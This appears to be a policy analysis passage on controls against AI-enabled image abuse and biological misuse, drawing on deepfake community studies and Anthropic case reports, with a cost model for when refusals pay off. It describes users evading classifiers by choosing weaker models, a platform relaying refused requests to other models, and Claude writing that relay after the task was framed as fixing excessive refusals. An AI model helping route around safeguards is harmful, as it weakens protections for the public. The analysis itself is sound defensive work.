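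People who could not make images got little help from that community. Only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image received one in a direct reply, although the automated labelling probably missed some. Learning to make images worked better than asking for them. Of 71 named users who began posting images during the study, 40 had earlier contact with members who taught others. Medeiros and colleagues therefore suggest disrupting the teachers, who wrote 1.3 per cent of the posts. This is plausible, but the study does not report how many people had the same contact and never made an image, so it can't show that the teaching caused users to start posting them.

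Commercial services let people make fake nude images without learning how. Investigators have found more than 100 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, but many services run as websites or as bots on the messaging app Telegram, so removing apps from the stores does not affect them. Bans on paid advertising similarly miss promotion by users. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned such services, and two-thirds contained a referral link, which earns users free credits for recruiting others. Even the ten most active promoters posted links on fewer than 15 days each, so banning individual promoters would achieve little. Mentions of the most popular service fell sharply after it reserved the right to cancel these rewards. The change evidently reduced promotion of the service, though some users moved to competitors and nobody measured how many images they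 made.

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent. It does not cover people who teach others to make such images or who supply the tools. A week after the House of Representatives passed the act, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, closed because a service provider had dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, compared the deepfake sections of three other sites with a mix of those sites' other pornographic sections, weighted to match the deepfake sections' earlier activity. On one site, the deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more new or returning contributors. Activity also rose on the other two sites.

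Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro attribute this mainly to displacement, which probably explains only part of it. MrDeepfakes had received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so its users would have had to become far more active to produce 737 extra posts on a single site. The rise there also began in March, before the vote. Better image generators could have increased deepfakes without affecting other pornography, and the comparison would not have removed that effect. The study is good evidence that closing one large site did not reduce activity on these three, but weak evidence about how much of their growth the closure caused.

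The study also does not test the law's main control on distribution, the requirement that platforms have a process for removing images at victims' request. That requirement took effect in May 2026, and the study's data end in September 2025. British rules also concentrate on distribution. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading. These measures can limit the audience, which matters a great deal to a victim, but they apply only after somebody has made the image. Some long-standing 4chan members had already moved to an encrypted messaging app, where they believed the American law did not apply.

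### Biological weapons and the limits of scripting

Analysts could write a crime script for eWhoring from hundreds of tutorials, but they have no comparable record of biological attacks by people using AI. They can name broad scenes, such as seeking information, obtaining materials, doing laboratory work and releasing the agent, and ask who controls each. If they fill in the detail from ordinary science or old state programmes, they may describe a different kind of offender. A detailed script could also help someone carry out an attack, which is a good reason to keep it general or restrict who can read it.

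Evaluators will also struggle to learn from results. If no attack happens in the 20 years after a new control begins, the yearly risk could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that rate there would be a 5 per cent chance of 20 years without an attack.

Average loss prevented is also a poor guide when one success could be catastrophic. In a hypothetical case, 20 people make attempts that would otherwise succeed, and a control has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one. A bank would be very happy with that record against fraud, but the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A second, independent control that stopped 90 per cent of the remainder would reduce this to just under 10 per cent. Defenders would therefore want several controls even if one prevents most of the expected loss.

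Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of biological research with both beneficial and harmful uses. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. Intent can be hard to establish even from inside a programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, where most of its thousands of employees believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

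One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu that could have made the virus more dangerous to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used only the weakest class, Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design. The project continued, but without the models that could have helped most. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, but its assessment is believable because the older models had limited ability in biology.

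An intermediary can also weaken a refusal. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to alter a mosquito-borne virus. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator regained access within days. The developer then changed the service to send biology requests directly to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

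The classifier was still useful in that case because the blocked request led investigators to the platform. A refusal can raise the risk of detection as well as the effort of committing the crime, if somebody follows it up. If the platform sends every sensitive request to another company's model first, Anthropic loses that warning.

The remaining cases involved work that the classifiers largely allowed. One customer of a reseller relay used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Two other researchers studied or redesigned toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from building known weapons, and blocking everything that could contribute to a new weapon would also block the search for new medicines. Anthropic therefore wants trusted-access programmes as well as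 classifiers.

All five cases involve trained people, most with institutional support. They could do much of the work without AI, so the uplift ceiling limits what a refusal could prevent. A refusal would hinder a novice who needed a model to explain every stage far more, but none of the cases involves one. The cases are therefore good evidence of how scientists get around access controls, but little evidence of how well refusals protect against the people Anthropic designed them to stop.

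### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Like a bank's hold on a transfer, this control on materials works whichever AI model the customer used, even if they used none. The company also knows that somebody is trying to obtain a physical product and where it should be delivered, which an AI provider usually doesn't.

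Screening covers only people who need to order DNA from a company that screens. The bird-flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus already, so a check on DNA orders might never have affected the project. Comparing orders with known dangerous sequences also works less well for new or redesigned toxins, which may have no close match on a list. Checking customers could help there, but honest scientists order unusual sequences too, and the checks can delay medical research.

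The law has left much of this voluntary. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework directed recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that screen, but it did not cover purchases made with private money. A May 2025 executive order called for officials to revise or replace it. British guidance from 2024 was voluntary, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with compulsory checks. These rules were still changing at the end of 2025 and may have changed since. As long as any supplier can legally skip the check, an offender can buy from that supplier, just as a gang can open mule accounts at the banks without holds.

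### When an early refusal deserves more weight

A refusal is more valuable when nobody can reliably block a later step, when the harm is irreversible and when the offender depends on AI. Both crimes here cause irreversible harm, because victims cannot make everyone forget a sexual image and nobody can undo an epidemic. The other two conditions vary with the offender. The entries in the table are judgements. They are based on the cases above, except for the novice's entries, because none of the cases involves a novice.

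| Offender | Later step that someone controls | Dependence on AI | Value of refusing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user of an image tool on a social network | Removal, after others may have seen the image | High | High |
| Skilled user with a downloaded image model | Sharing, unless it happens in private groups | High, but nobody supervises the model | None once they have the model |
| Novice seeking a biological weapon | Perhaps an order for materials | Very high | Very high |
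| Trained scientist with a laboratory | Perhaps the institution or a supplier | Low | Low, but it may alert an investigator |

Irreversible harm also changes how many honest requests a provider should be willing to refuse. In the invoice example, an average fraudulent attempt brought in $200. If one request in 10,000 is fraudulent, refusing every request prevents at most 2 cents of fraud per request, far less than the $2 cost of turning away an honest customer. But if one request in 10 million for a particular kind of biological help would lead to harm worth $100 billion, refusing every such request would prevent an average of $10,000 of harm per request. A provider could then justify refusing almost everyone, even though nearly all of them are honest, unless the research is worth more than $10,000 per request. This is the strongest reason to check customers individually instead of refusing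 or helping everyone.

The calculation assumes that a refused offender cannot switch to an equally good model. The scientists' platform could, so one developer's refusals mostly sent the requests to other models. The developer of an open-weight model can reliably prevent such help only before release, by withholding the model or leaving the dangerous ability out of it.
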